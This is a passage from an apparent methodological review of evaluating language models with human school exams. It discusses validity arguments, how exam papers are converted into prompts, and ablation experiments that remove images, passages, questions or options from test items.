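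The argument also supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, which is a call to stop evaluating AI with human tests. If nobody has checked for invariance, a score can't yet support a claim about a human trait, but it may still be useful for something else. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that comparing models with people on such tests can be informative.

Their alternative, tests made specially for AI, needs much the same work. Test makers would have to calibrate these tests on a population of models, and it is unclear what sample would be representative. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few originals. Agreement with older benchmarks would not be enough to validate a new test either, since scores on both can rise together simply because some models are larger and had more training data.

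Even standard checks of validity can conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied two to a group of economic benchmarks. A structural analysis found no distinct economic ability behind the scores, but a representation with several factors predicted scores on a held-out economic benchmark slightly better than a single general index did. The second result suggests that the economic benchmarks measure something distinct.

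### Ranking models without measuring a trait

Some researchers, such as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, defend benchmarks without claiming that they measure any human trait. His essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, draws mainly on evidence from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image-recognition programs. When researchers tried the same kinds of program on other collections, the scores changed but the rankings mostly stayed the same. Hardt concludes that science mainly gets rankings from benchmarks, rather than scores. On this view, a school reading exam can be useful even if it doesn't measure a model's reading ability, provided that better models score higher than worse ones.

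Anyone who takes this position can't say what a score of 85% shows about a model, because only the order counts. They also can't use the scores to compare models with students. Sühr and colleagues agree that rankings are valuable but argue that the order is stable only among models with the same training data. Students are not in that group, so a model that beats them on one exam may not beat them on a different task.

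Hardt points out that language models are trained on different data. Evaluators don't know what data a model was trained on, and a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because developers use what they know about the kind of task, not the test items themselves. The three researchers don't consider it malpractice, but it can make one family of models look better than another. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the strongest ones.

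Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 24 benchmarks, including two sets of school science questions, ranked 61 fairly small models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks typically agreed on about 76% of pairs. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55. The researchers then trained every model on practice questions for each benchmark before testing it. The average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs, so much of the disagreement seems to have come from unequal preparation.

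Ranking models after equal preparation shows which does best once trained for the task, but many users want to know how a model performs as released. Equal preparation is also impractical for many exams. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training questions, and one year's exam paper has a few dozen questions.

Without that preparation, a ranking may depend on details of the procedure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings with those of HELM, an established evaluation project. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four others, where a program checked free-text answers for an exact match. The second figure is probably lower because HELM had shown the models sample answers first. Only three models were in both sets of results, so both figures are very rough. *BenchBrowser* (2026) also found that test sets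 on the same topic can produce quite different rankings, some of them reversed. The ranking defence is therefore weaker for language models than it was for ImageNet. An exam gives some idea of how models will rank elsewhere, but a tau of 0.52 means that about one pair of models in four swaps order.

### Claiming only success on this kind of task

An evaluator can also make a narrower claim, saying that a model answers 90% of questions like those in this exam rather than that it reads well. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues distinguish between a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, and a construct, which they can only assess indirectly. Accuracy on textbook questions about linear algebra is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct, which evaluators might assess through varied sets of problems and expert judgement. The further a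 claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence it needs, so a score on textbook questions supports a claim about similar questions more easily than one about mathematical reasoning.

This avoids most of the objection from Sühr and colleagues, because the claim no longer involves a human trait. But it also removes most of the reason for using an exam, since schools give reading tests to find out how well pupils read. Researchers can still report that a model got more marks than the average student on the same questions, but not that it reads better.

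The narrow claim needs some support too, because "questions like these" is vague. A set of AIME problems might represent competition problems, problems with convenient numbers or school mathematics in general, and the same score could be a good estimate for one of these and a bad one for another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly holds that any benchmark score by itself describes performance on a particular dataset, and that further conclusions require extra assumptions.

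Davis thought that most supposed advantages of exams were minor or illusory, and that the one serious advantage was that people readily accept a pass as an achievement. But the public's familiarity with exams also leads them to read too much into a pass. In 2013 researchers gave a program called ConceptNet part of an intelligence test for young children and titled their paper "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". Newspapers reported that the program was as clever as a four-year-old, although it couldn't chat or make up a story. The researchers later changed the title. Davis thought that an AI program has no mental age, because no human has the same mixture of abilities.

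### From one answer to a decision

People in this dispute are often defending or attacking different claims. In a 1990 essay, the measurement theorist Michael Kane set out a way to separate such claims. According to *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, one first states the whole chain of inferences from the observed score to the decision somebody wants to base on it, and then evaluates the evidence for that chain. *The interpretation-use argument* reports that some specialists find the method too flexible to be practical. But that flexibility helps when the test taker is as unusual as a language model.

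*Validation of educational assessments*, an introduction for medical educators, describes four inferences:

- **Scoring** goes from what the test taker did to a mark.
- **Generalisation** goes from the marks on a sample of items to performance across the test setting.
- **Extrapolation** goes from the test setting to real life.
- **Decision** goes from expected performance in real life to an action.

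An invented reading item uses a short story in which Ines finds a letter addressed to her brother. She hears him on the stairs, puts the letter back in a drawer, and at dinner asks him whether the post has come. Students choose the reason she asks from four options, and the correct answer is that she wants him to think she hasn't seen the letter.

A student ticks the right box and gets one mark. The scoring is sound if the key is correct and the scanner reads the tick. But a guess would earn the mark one time in four, so generalising from the score requires the rest of the paper. Suppose the student gets 32 of 40 items right, which is 80% with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the items follow a good blueprint, another paper built to it should give a similar result.

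The school then extrapolates to reading outside the exam, such as textbooks and official letters. It can support this with the records of earlier students, if those with high marks also did well in courses with a lot of reading. It doesn't need to check that the student knows a letter in a closed drawer is out of sight. Finally, it decides that this student doesn't need extra reading lessons. For that, it should have evidence that the lessons help students with low marks and that students with marks like this student's can do without them.

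When a language model chooses the same option, even scoring the answer is harder. The model may give its answer in the middle of a paragraph, and if the marking program fails to find it, the program marks a correct answer wrong. The model may also answer differently on a second run, so the evaluator has to decide in advance which run counts.

A model's score of 32 out of 40 has the same standard error as a student's, but only if the items are a fair sample of the questions in the claim. If the story was in the training data, a correct answer may be weak evidence of how the model would handle a new story. Exams also rarely contain the same question in several wordings, as Bean and colleagues note. Models are known to be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so the exam can't show whether the model would still be right if a question were reworded.

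Suppose a housing charity wants to use the model to summarise letters from tenants. It would have to extrapolate from the exam score, and the objections of Davis and of Sühr and colleagues are strongest against this step. The school had records of earlier students to connect exam marks with other reading, but those records don't cover models. A model might do well on short stories and miss a deadline in a 20-page tenancy agreement. An evaluator can avoid extrapolating by claiming only that the model succeeds on tasks like those in the exam, but the charity can't use that claim to judge how well the model would summarise its letters.

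The evidence the charity needs depends on what it is deciding. If it has already tested two models on letters and only wants the better one, a reliable ranking is enough, and Hardt's defence covers that use. If it is deciding whether to use a model at all, it needs to know how often the summaries are wrong and how a mistake could harm a tenant. It can only find that out by checking summaries of real letters.

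## What is lost when an exam paper becomes a prompt

To test a model on a printed exam question, someone must first convert the question into text and images that the model can process. The adapted question often differs from the one students answered. Benchmark builders usually describe the conversion in their papers. Their descriptions are good evidence of what they removed or rewrote, but weaker evidence of how the changes affected scores, because builders seldom test a model on both versions.

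Takami and colleagues converted the ninth-grade papers from Japan's 2022 national assessment and gave one of the more detailed descriptions of the process. Other test builders made different choices at almost every step.

### Obtaining a paper and sharing it

Takami and colleagues could download the Japanese papers and answer keys, but some other sources have gaps and errors. In *Disce aut Deficere*, Mercorio, Mezzanzanica and colleagues (2024) made a benchmark from INVALSI, Italy's national school tests. According to the later published version, *A Benchmark to Evaluate LLMs' Proficiency on Italian Student Competencies*, they used a database built for teachers and researchers. The database lacked a few questions, some practice tests had lost their answer options, and some labels were wrong.

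Copyright can prevent a benchmark builder from republishing an exam paper that anyone can download. In Hiroshima Prefecture, the 2022 entrance test in Japanese for public high schools quotes a novel and a book about plants, both from commercial publishers. In *令和４年度広島県公立高等学校入学者選抜 一般学力検査の結果*, its report on the tests, the prefecture's board of education warns that the questions contain copyrighted material and limits use of the booklet to purposes such as training within schools. A benchmark builder would need permission to use the passages or would have to leave out every question about them.

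Benchmark papers tend to say little about the rights to exam texts. Mercorio and colleagues released their items under the MIT licence, a permissive licence designed for software. They stress that the tests are public but don't explain how they cleared the rights to the reading passages. Takami and colleagues call their dataset "legally clean" without naming a licence. Santos and colleagues list everything in the public release of BLUEX v2, their set of written questions from two Brazilian universities, but don't name a licence for the exam texts either. All three teams may have the rights they need, but a reader can't tell from the papers.

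Some builders also hold questions back to keep them out of training data. For this reason, Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), who tested models on 701 picture puzzles from primary-school examinations in Zambia and India in *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, published their prompts and code but kept the images and answer keys private. Outsiders therefore can't check the conversion without asking for access.

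### From the page to plain text

Santos and colleagues used two programs to extract the text of the Brazilian papers, one that reads the text stored in a PDF file and one that recognises letters in an image. They then used a set of rules to split the text into questions and sub-questions, which they matched by position with the answers in a separate booklet. One missed sub-question can misalign every answer after it, so the four people who corrected the scanning errors also checked the division into questions.

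Misread text makes an item harder for reasons unrelated to the subject. For example, if a program misses the raised 3 in 2³, the question is now about 23. Japanese exam pages are especially difficult to convert because they mix horizontal and vertical text in panels of uneven shape. Takami and colleagues converted the questions by hand, which is practical for 44 items but not for thousands.

Whoever converts a page also has to decide on a reading order. In one of the Japanese science questions, for example, the printed page shows two students comparing a weather map with readings from the instruments in their schoolyard, which is at point P on the map. A discussion in speech balloons begins with the fact that the map gives the air pressure at P as 1016 hectopascals, but the instruments show only 916. The figures differ because mapmakers convert each reading to what it would be at sea level,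 and P is high up. The test taker then has to complete a sentence about a diagram of columns of air, choosing from three options. The correct one, which 54.5% of students chose, is that the column at P becomes shorter.

Takami and colleagues converted this page into Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. The words are in a single sequence, with a link to an image file in place of each figure. The conversion removed the speech balloons and panels, which visually connected remarks to the figures next to them. The file also doesn't mark the place in a figure that a question refers to.

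In their introduction, Takami and colleagues describe a process that tags each panel, describes its contents and links sub-questions to the panels they need. But in their account of the dataset, they say they added no annotations to the text or figures. Their sample record lists which image files belong to the whole question and which to a sub-question, so a model can be given the right figure but gets no help finding the relevant part of it.

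For this item, the conversion probably helps the model more than it hurts. Someone has already worked out the order of the discussion, and the text describes P as high up, so a model could answer without looking at the diagram. But if the claim is that a model can cope with a real exam page, finding the way around the page is part of the construct, and the adapted item no longer tests it.

Formulas lose less in the conversion. Takami and colleagues wrote them in LaTeX, a typesetting language that keeps the structure of an expression. Typed as ordinary text, "1/2x" could mean half of x or one divided by 2x, but LaTeX distinguishes the two, as the printed page does. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models for Spanish Language* (Miranda, Pichardo-Lagunas and colleagues, 2023) used the notation of the Wolfram mathematics software for the same purpose when testing GPT-3.5 and Bard,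 two early chatbot models, on sample admission exams from Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute.

### Figures

The Japanese dataset has 69 image files: 34 for science, 27 for mathematics and 8 for Japanese. Takami and colleagues sent a model each item's text with all its images, and shrank any file over seven megabytes. Some items, such as a mathematics question about a histogram, depend completely on their images, and removing the images lowered the models' average score in science.

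Huti and colleagues changed the page much less. Their puzzles have hardly any words, and in a typical one the pupil picks the shape that comes next in a series. The researchers cropped each question and its options from the PDF by hand and saved them as a single black-and-white image. They didn't sharpen it or clean up photocopying marks, because they wanted to know how models would handle the questions in the form pupils and teachers have them.

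The 45 models tested averaged 38% accuracy on clean images and about 30% on those with the most serious flaws, where guessing would give 25%. The flawed images show different questions, which may be harder anyway, so image quality may not explain the whole difference. Whether the flaws should count depends on what the scores are meant to show, and they clearly should if a school that relies on photocopies wants to use the model.

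BLUEX v2 has no images in its prompts, although 220 of its 395 questions originally had at least one. Santos and colleagues wanted to compare models that accept images with models that don't, so they had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, write a caption for each image. All 21 models in the comparison received these captions instead of the images. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview was one of the 21 and ranked fifth.

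Santos and colleagues warn that a caption may omit or distort a detail, and that models with good vision may score lower than they would with the real image. A caption can also raise scores, because its writer saw the question along with the image and knew what to look for. If a question asks in which month a river was highest, and the caption mentions that the graph peaks in March, the model doesn't have to read the graph, which is the part a student would have found difficult.

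The models averaged 7.69 out of 10 on questions with images and 8.23 on the rest. The questions with images may be harder in other ways, so this gap doesn't measure how much replacing the images with captions lowered the scores. Measuring that would require giving the same models the same questions with the real images.

### A different form of answer

Multiple-choice items are the easiest to mark, so a dataset builder may be tempted to keep only those. In the Japanese dataset, 20 of the 44 items are multiple-choice: 11 of 21 in science, 4 of 14 in mathematics and 5 of 9 in Japanese. Keeping only these would remove 55% of the dataset, including 10 of the 14 mathematics items.

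Keeping only the multiple-choice items might hardly change a paper's average difficulty. *令和４年度全国学力・学習状況調査の結果*, the official summary of the national results, reports that students averaged 52.0% on the whole mathematics paper and 53.0% on its four multiple-choice items. They averaged 36.8% on the five items that required a written explanation. The examiners also classed five items as tests of thinking, judgement and expression, and the average on those was 36.8% too, so they are almost certainly the same five. A multiple-choice version would therefore look about as hard as the original but contain nothing from that category, which is a clear case of construct under-representation.

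Even the classification of items by format can change. The official summary counts 15 multiple-choice items in science, while the dataset has 11, possibly because some items need more than one letter. For example, a question about planning an experiment with a touch panel required students to choose a pair, but the dataset's multiple-choice prompt accepts only one letter.

Other builders rewrite items instead of dropping them. The Italian tests sometimes ask children to underline a word or draw lines to match ideas in two groups. Mercorio and colleagues turned such tasks into multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. A random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right when a child can underline any word in a 12-word sentence, but a 1 in 4 chance when the item offers four words. A matching task with four ideas on each side has 24 possible solutions, and if the adapted item lists only four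 of them, a test taker can also rule some out by spotting a single wrong pair.

One of the Italian spelling questions gives children a sentence with a box before each of two words, and they write *h* in a box if the word needs it. Some forms of the Italian verb for "to have" begin with *h*, but others, such as *avevo* ("I had"), do not. The adapted version shown in the paper replaces a box with two asterisks and asks whether the letter is necessary. The 17 models gave only 6 correct answers out of 68 on the benchmark's four spelling questions. It is hard to tell how many of the errors came from poor spelling and how many from confusion about the asterisks.

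Two teams can also make quite different benchmarks from the same exam. Puccetti, Cassese and Esuli (2024), in *The Invalsi Benchmarks*, built a much larger set from the Italian tests. Mercorio and colleagues point out that it has no open-ended questions, while theirs has 33. Anyone reporting how well a model does "on INVALSI" therefore needs to specify which version the model took.

### Questions that never reach the model

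Takami and colleagues describe their dataset as containing all the publicly available ninth-grade items from 2022, but it has 44 items and the official summary lists 49. The five missing items are all from the Japanese paper, which had 14 items; the science and mathematics counts match. The dataset gives the student average in Japanese as 69.3%, which is the official figure for all 14 items, so it is the wrong number to compare with a model's score on the nine in the dataset.

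Santos and colleagues left out the essays and then excluded 39 of the remaining 919 sub-questions (4.2%) because the expected answers contained images. These were the questions where a student had to draw something, so a model's score on the other 880 doesn't measure whether it can draw a graph or a diagram.

Mercorio and colleagues mostly accepted or rejected whole tests. They kept 11 of 58, avoiding those with questions that required looking at images or were hard to rephrase. This is probably better than deleting single questions from every test, since each remaining test keeps roughly the balance its authors planned. But the 11 tests may not be typical of the 58.

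Exclusions can decide whether a model passes. Each of the Mexican exams had 140 questions. Miranda and colleagues described some images in words and dropped the questions where this was impossible, which left 126, 122 and 126. They then scaled the pass marks, which came from the previous year's 130-question exam, to the number of questions they kept. Scaling the marks this way assumes the dropped questions were no harder for the models than the rest.

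On the engineering exam, both models got 73 of the 126 questions right, or 57.9%. The least selective programmes required 53.8% and the median programme 57.7%, so Miranda and colleagues concluded that the models had earned admission to at least half of the programmes. If the models had guessed on the 14 missing questions, each with four options, they would have gained about 3.5 marks, for a total of 76.5 out of 140, or 54.6%. That would still be enough for the least selective programmes, but about three-quarters of the programmes required more.

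Removing faulty questions is easier to defend, though it also affects comparisons with people. Three adults attempted every puzzle in the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. Huti and colleagues dropped 34 questions on which no two of them agreed on an answer or at least two refused to choose, and ten more with serious errors. All three adults agreed on 658 of the remaining 701 questions, or 94%. The researchers treat this figure as the minimum a model should reach to be useful in a classroom. Had they kept the 34 disputed questions, agreement would have been about 90%. The best model at the time of the study, in January 2026, scored 78%, so it would have fallen short either way.

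### What the model is told to do

Exam papers include instructions for filling in the answer booklet. Huti and colleagues deleted them, which did no harm because a model has no booklet. But test builders must then write their own instructions, and these can change the task.

For multiple-choice items, Takami and colleagues asked for a single letter with no explanation. By default they didn't add the full text of the options to the prompt, partly to encourage models to use the images. This works when the options are in an image or already in the question text. If the options are in neither, a model may work out the answer, for example that a column of air is shorter, and still not know which letter to give.

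For open-ended items, the researchers asked models for a one-line answer with no explanation. This suits a numerical answer, but one mathematics item asks students to show that the sum of two even numbers that differ by 4 is always a multiple of 4. If the smaller number is 2n, the sum is 2n + (2n + 4) = 4(n + 1), and a complete answer also has to state that n + 1 is a whole number. Because the explanation is the answer to this item, a model that follows the instruction too literally loses marks. The researchers also told models not to leave anything blank, although 19.6% of students had left this item blank.

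GPT-5 got an extra line of instructions because in early trials it sometimes returned nothing or wrote too much. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what each model knows, but it means the models didn't all take quite the same test. Santos and colleagues gave every model the same template and scored every missing answer as zero, even when the cause was a connection error or a content filter, so a model could lose marks for a technical failure as if it didn't know the answer.

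Miranda and colleagues went further by rewording or clarifying questions that GPT-3.5 or Bard failed to interpret, until they got an answer. Candidates in an exam hall don't get this help, and the makers of England's tests avoid this kind of change after the final trial.

### Outside the examination room

Students had 50 minutes for each of the Japanese papers, and some of their mistakes and blank answers will have come from running short of time. This doesn't happen to a model that receives one item at a time. If the exam is meant to measure only knowledge, time pressure adds construct-irrelevant variance to the students' scores but not to the model's. If it is also meant to measure speed, the model's score doesn't cover everything the exam was designed to test.

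Children and models have different aids available to them. A model with access to a calculator or a search engine has help that many exams forbid, but a child can turn the page around or sketch a fold in the margin, while a model gets a fixed image. Folding puzzles were the hardest type for the models in the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, and Huti and colleagues suggest letting future models use software for geometry. That might be fairer, but the models would then be taking a different test from the one the children took.

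Researchers usually drop handwriting without comment when they turn an exam paper into a prompt. The Japanese paper includes questions about semi-cursive writing and dictation items where students write characters from memory. The models failed the dictation items, but a future success would show less than a student's, because a model can type a character by selecting it, without knowing how to form the strokes.

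The order of an exam's questions matters when one part builds on another. Takami and colleagues put the main text of a question and one sub-question in each prompt. Santos and colleagues also included the earlier sub-questions and the model's own answers to them, so a mistake in part (a) could carry over into part (b), as it might for a student. But a student who gets an absurd result in part (b) can go back and correct part (a), which the models could not do.

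### Which way the changes push a score

The table gives the likely direction of each change's effect. Most of these directions are judgements based on what the change does to the task, since the builders rarely measured the effects.

| Change | Likely effect on the model | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|
| A person sets the reading order | Easier | Under-representation, if the claim covers real exam pages |
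| Misread letters or formulas | Harder | Construct-irrelevant variance |
| Lost links between text and places in a figure | Harder when the figure is needed | Construct-irrelevant variance |
| Captions replace images | Easier or harder, depending on the caption | Under-representation of reading figures, plus irrelevant variance from the captions |
| Answer options replace underlining, drawing lines or writing | Usually easier | Under-representation, plus irrelevant variance from guessing |
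| Questions with images, drawings or essays left out | Easier if the model is weak at these | Under-representation |
| Missing options, or no room for an explanation | Harder | Construct-irrelevant variance |
| Rewording until the model answers | Easier | Construct-irrelevant variance |
| No time limit | Easier | Under-representation if speed matters; otherwise an unfair comparison with students |
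| No handwriting | Usually easier | Under-representation, if writing by hand is part of the construct |
| Sub-questions given separately | Harder if they build on earlier parts | Construct-irrelevant variance |

When one change to a paper raises a model's score and another lowers it, the score can stay the same but mean something different. Suppose a model would get 30 of the 40 items on the original paper right, or 75%. The builder leaves out 12 items with figures, of which the model would have got six right, so it should now get 24 of the remaining 28. It then gets three of those 24 wrong because their formulas were copied badly. Its score is 21 out of 28, again 75%, but this no longer covers items with figures and understates how well the model can do on the rest.

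### When the source exam is on a computer

Some of these losses occur because the exams start on paper, and Japan's assessment is gradually moving to computers. The education ministry, MEXT (2025), argued for using computers and item response theory (IRT) in the assessment from 2025, including in ninth-grade science. In April 2026, ninth-graders took the English test online. The Shiga board of education's summary of that year's results, *令和８年度全国学力・学習状況調査の結果の概要* (2026), includes average IRT scores.

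A benchmark builder with access to the on-screen questions could copy their text without scanning, but comparing a model with students might become harder. As with PISA, an evaluator would need the estimated properties of each question, as well as the model's percentage of correct answers, to place the model on the students' scale.

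## Experiments that change one feature of an exam item

Converting an exam paper into prompts usually changes several things at once, so researchers can't tell from the scores which change mattered. Some have therefore altered a single feature of an item, such as its image or its passage, and given both versions to the same models. If a model does almost as well on a reading test without the passages, it can't have needed them for most of the questions. Psychologists gave students reading tests without the passages more than thirty years ago, and their results suggest that some of the shortcuts models can use were already in the exams.

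### Allowing for lucky guesses

A model that has lost the passage can still get some multiple-choice questions right by luck. The usual correction is

c = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p is the share of items answered correctly, k is the number of options, and c is the estimated share of items to which the test taker knew the answer. The formula assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or guesses, with an equal chance of choosing each option. The expected share of correct answers is then p = c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives the correction.

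Suppose a model answers 95% of four-option items correctly with the passage and 45% without it. Correcting for the 25% expected from guessing gives 0.70/0.75, or about 93%, with the passage and 0.20/0.75, or about 27%, without it. Without the passage, the model therefore keeps nearly half of its raw score but less than a third of its corrected score.

The assumption is often false. A student who can rule out two of the four options on every item, and guesses between the other two, will get about 50% right. The formula credits this student with knowing a third of the answers, although the student was never sure of one. A test taker who falls for tempting wrong options can score less than 25%, which makes c negative. The correction is still useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams*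 (Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula, under the name Cohen's kappa, to combine subjects with three and four options per question.

### Removing the image

Takami and colleagues gave nine models the items from Japan's ninth-grade assessment with and without their images. The clearest effect was in science, where average accuracy on the multiple-choice items fell from 64.6% to 53.5% without images. On the open-ended science items, the character overlap between the models' answers and the expected ones, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.474 to 0.354. In mathematics, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, while the open-ended score hardly changed. In Japanese, the models did slightly better on multiple choice without the images, rising from 82.2% to 86.7%.

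These percentages come from very few items. Nine models answered 11 science items, getting 64 of 99 answers right with images and 53 without. Without images, the number of right answers went from 30 to 28 out of 36 in mathematics and from 37 to 39 out of 45 in Japanese. Takami and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble reading vertical Japanese text in images, but a difference of two answers is probably too small to need an explanation.

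The models still got more than half of the multiple-choice science items right without the images. For some items, such as the one about air pressure, the text contains enough information to answer the question. A wrong answer without the image is not always evidence that the model had been reading a diagram, because removing the image also removed any answer options printed in it.

In a larger experiment, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from 1,626 university-level questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. The benchmark's builders had already excluded questions that a text-only model could answer, but the best of nine models, Qwen3.5-27B, still scored 33.0% without images, compared with 51.3% with them. After correction for guessing, these scores become 26% and 46%, so more than half of the model's success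 didn't depend on the images.

### Removing the passage

The most recent figures for school reading tests come from RACE, the collection of English tests for Chinese students. Eltahir and colleagues gave eleven models 380 RACE questions with and without the passages. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores are probably lower than these models can achieve. The table shows four of the eleven models, and the last column applies the correction for guessing.

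| Model | With passage | Without passage | Without passage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 67.4% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 56.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 54.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6% | 47.1% | 29.5% |

The models that scored highest and lowest with the passages also did so without them. So a new model may score higher on RACE partly because it is better at working out what a passage probably contained. Some models may also remember these questions, which have been public since 2017.

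But many of the items are easy for anyone to guess. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained a much older kind of system on an extended version of RACE, once with the passages and once without. The system answered 85.0% of new questions correctly with passages and 57.3% without. One question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Anyone can rule out David without reading the passage, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three.

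To find such items automatically, Liusie and colleagues calculated an effective number of options, 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the probabilities p that the passage-free system gives to the options. If the system gives two options 50% each and the others 0%, H is 1 and the effective number is 2. If it gives all four options 25%, H is 2 and the effective number is 4, as it should be for a question that requires the passage.

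Three graduate student volunteers then answered some of the questions without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions with the fewest effective options, and 32% on the 100 with the most. So when the system could answer an item without reading the passage, people usually could too. However, a teenager who is still learning English may not be able to use the same clues as a graduate student.

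Better exams are less vulnerable to guessing without the passage, but they can still be guessed to some extent. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) tested a similar system on Cambridge English exams at four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced). Accuracy without the passages was between 49% and 51% at every level, while accuracy with them was 90.4% at B1 and 56.9% at C1, the second-highest level. The researchers took this as evidence that the harder exams are harder because of the reading, since the questions are about equally easy to guess. The comparison also shows that the passages raised the system's accuracy at C1 by only about 6 to 8 percentage points, which could not be seen from the 56.9% score alone.

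Researchers had found the same weakness in the American SAT long before this. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, gave 197 college students SAT reading questions with the passages deleted. The students scored well above chance. Those who did better without the passages tended to have higher SAT verbal scores, and the questions that were hardest without the passages tended to be the hardest in the normal test. The College Board revised the SAT in 1994, but a later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, found much the same pattern in the new version and reported that more than 60% of the items were flawed.

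Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students with good verbal skills how they answered the questions without the passages. They most often said they had chosen answers that fitted the other questions, or had worked out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and answers. These strategies were also the most likely to succeed. According to Education Week (1994), the researchers tested 350 high school juniors and compared them with 10,000 students who had taken the questions with the passages. The share of correct answers differed by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. On RACE, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29 points lower on average without the passages. The tests and test takers are too different for a close comparison, but models don't seem unusual in being able to answer without reading the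 passages.

Removing the guessable items as a remedy can leave very few questions. Eltahir and colleagues checked which RACE questions at least two of three models answered correctly without the passage. This happened for 64.4% of the questions, compared with the 15.6% expected from random guessing. They kept the full set because they needed several questions about each passage and removing the guessable ones would have left too few.

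A model's score without the passages doesn't measure how much of its normal score comes from guessing, because a model that could have guessed an answer may still use the passage when it has one. Items whose passage contradicts what a reader would expect can help separate the two, because guessing leads to the wrong answer on them. Liusie and colleagues found a small number of these items in RACE, and their passage-free system did badly on them.

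### Removing the question too

Some researchers go further and show a model only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did this with 12 models and 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. One benchmark was ARC, a set of school science questions collected by the institute that built Aristo. All the models beat random guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right. Letting the models reason before they answered significantly improved the options-only score in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

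To find out how models chose answers without seeing the question, Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of reasoning that three models had written for ARC items. Sometimes a model relied on a superficial cue, such as one number looking "messier" than the others. More often it recalled facts about the options, rejected false ones or tried to guess the missing question. Guessed questions matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when the model then chose the right option, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Superficial cues were more common behind wrong answers than right ones.

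This evidence depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how a model chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in several ways. For example, they made two options identical, and the models always either mentioned the duplication or changed their answer. The researchers still regard the reasoning as "soft evidence", because passing these checks doesn't prove that it is a full account.

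They also traced the model's success on one item to a fault in the options. The question was which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer, the model chose the bottle. Guides to writing multiple-choice questions warn against an option that stands out like this, so in this case the fault was in the source exam.

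Benchmark builders can also introduce such faults. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on new items. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro's builders had used a language model to write extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues think this made the right ones easier to pick out. Without the training, the model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. The result shows that the options contain cues, but not that ordinary models use them when they can also see the question.

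### Reordering the options

Models may answer a question differently when its options are reordered, even though the question is the same. Eltahir and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues, who found that language models tend to choose options in certain positions. That paper tested models from 2023 and earlier, so the size of the effect may be different for current models.

This preference can change a score when the right answers are unevenly spread across the options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 items and chooses option A whenever it is unsure. It scores 70 if A is correct for 10 of the other 40 items, and 80 if A is correct for 20 of them.

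One solution, called CircularEval, is to ask each question once for every rotation of the options and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. The model in the example would get each unknown item right in exactly one of the four rotations, so it would score 60 however the builder had arranged the answers. A model that guessed at random would get an item right in all four rotations with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. But this test is stricter than the one students took, because they saw each question only once and their item facilities therefore include some lucky guesses.

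Some indirect evidence suggests that order matters less for the average scores of newer models. Eltahir and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with the questions and options reshuffled, and no score changed by more than 3 percentage points. The questions weren't from school exams, though, and an average can stay the same while many individual answers change.

### Removing the options

A model that can recognise the right answer in a list may be unable to produce it. Chandak and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. The model got about half of the problems right when it had to write its own answers, and did much better on a multiple-choice version of the same problems.

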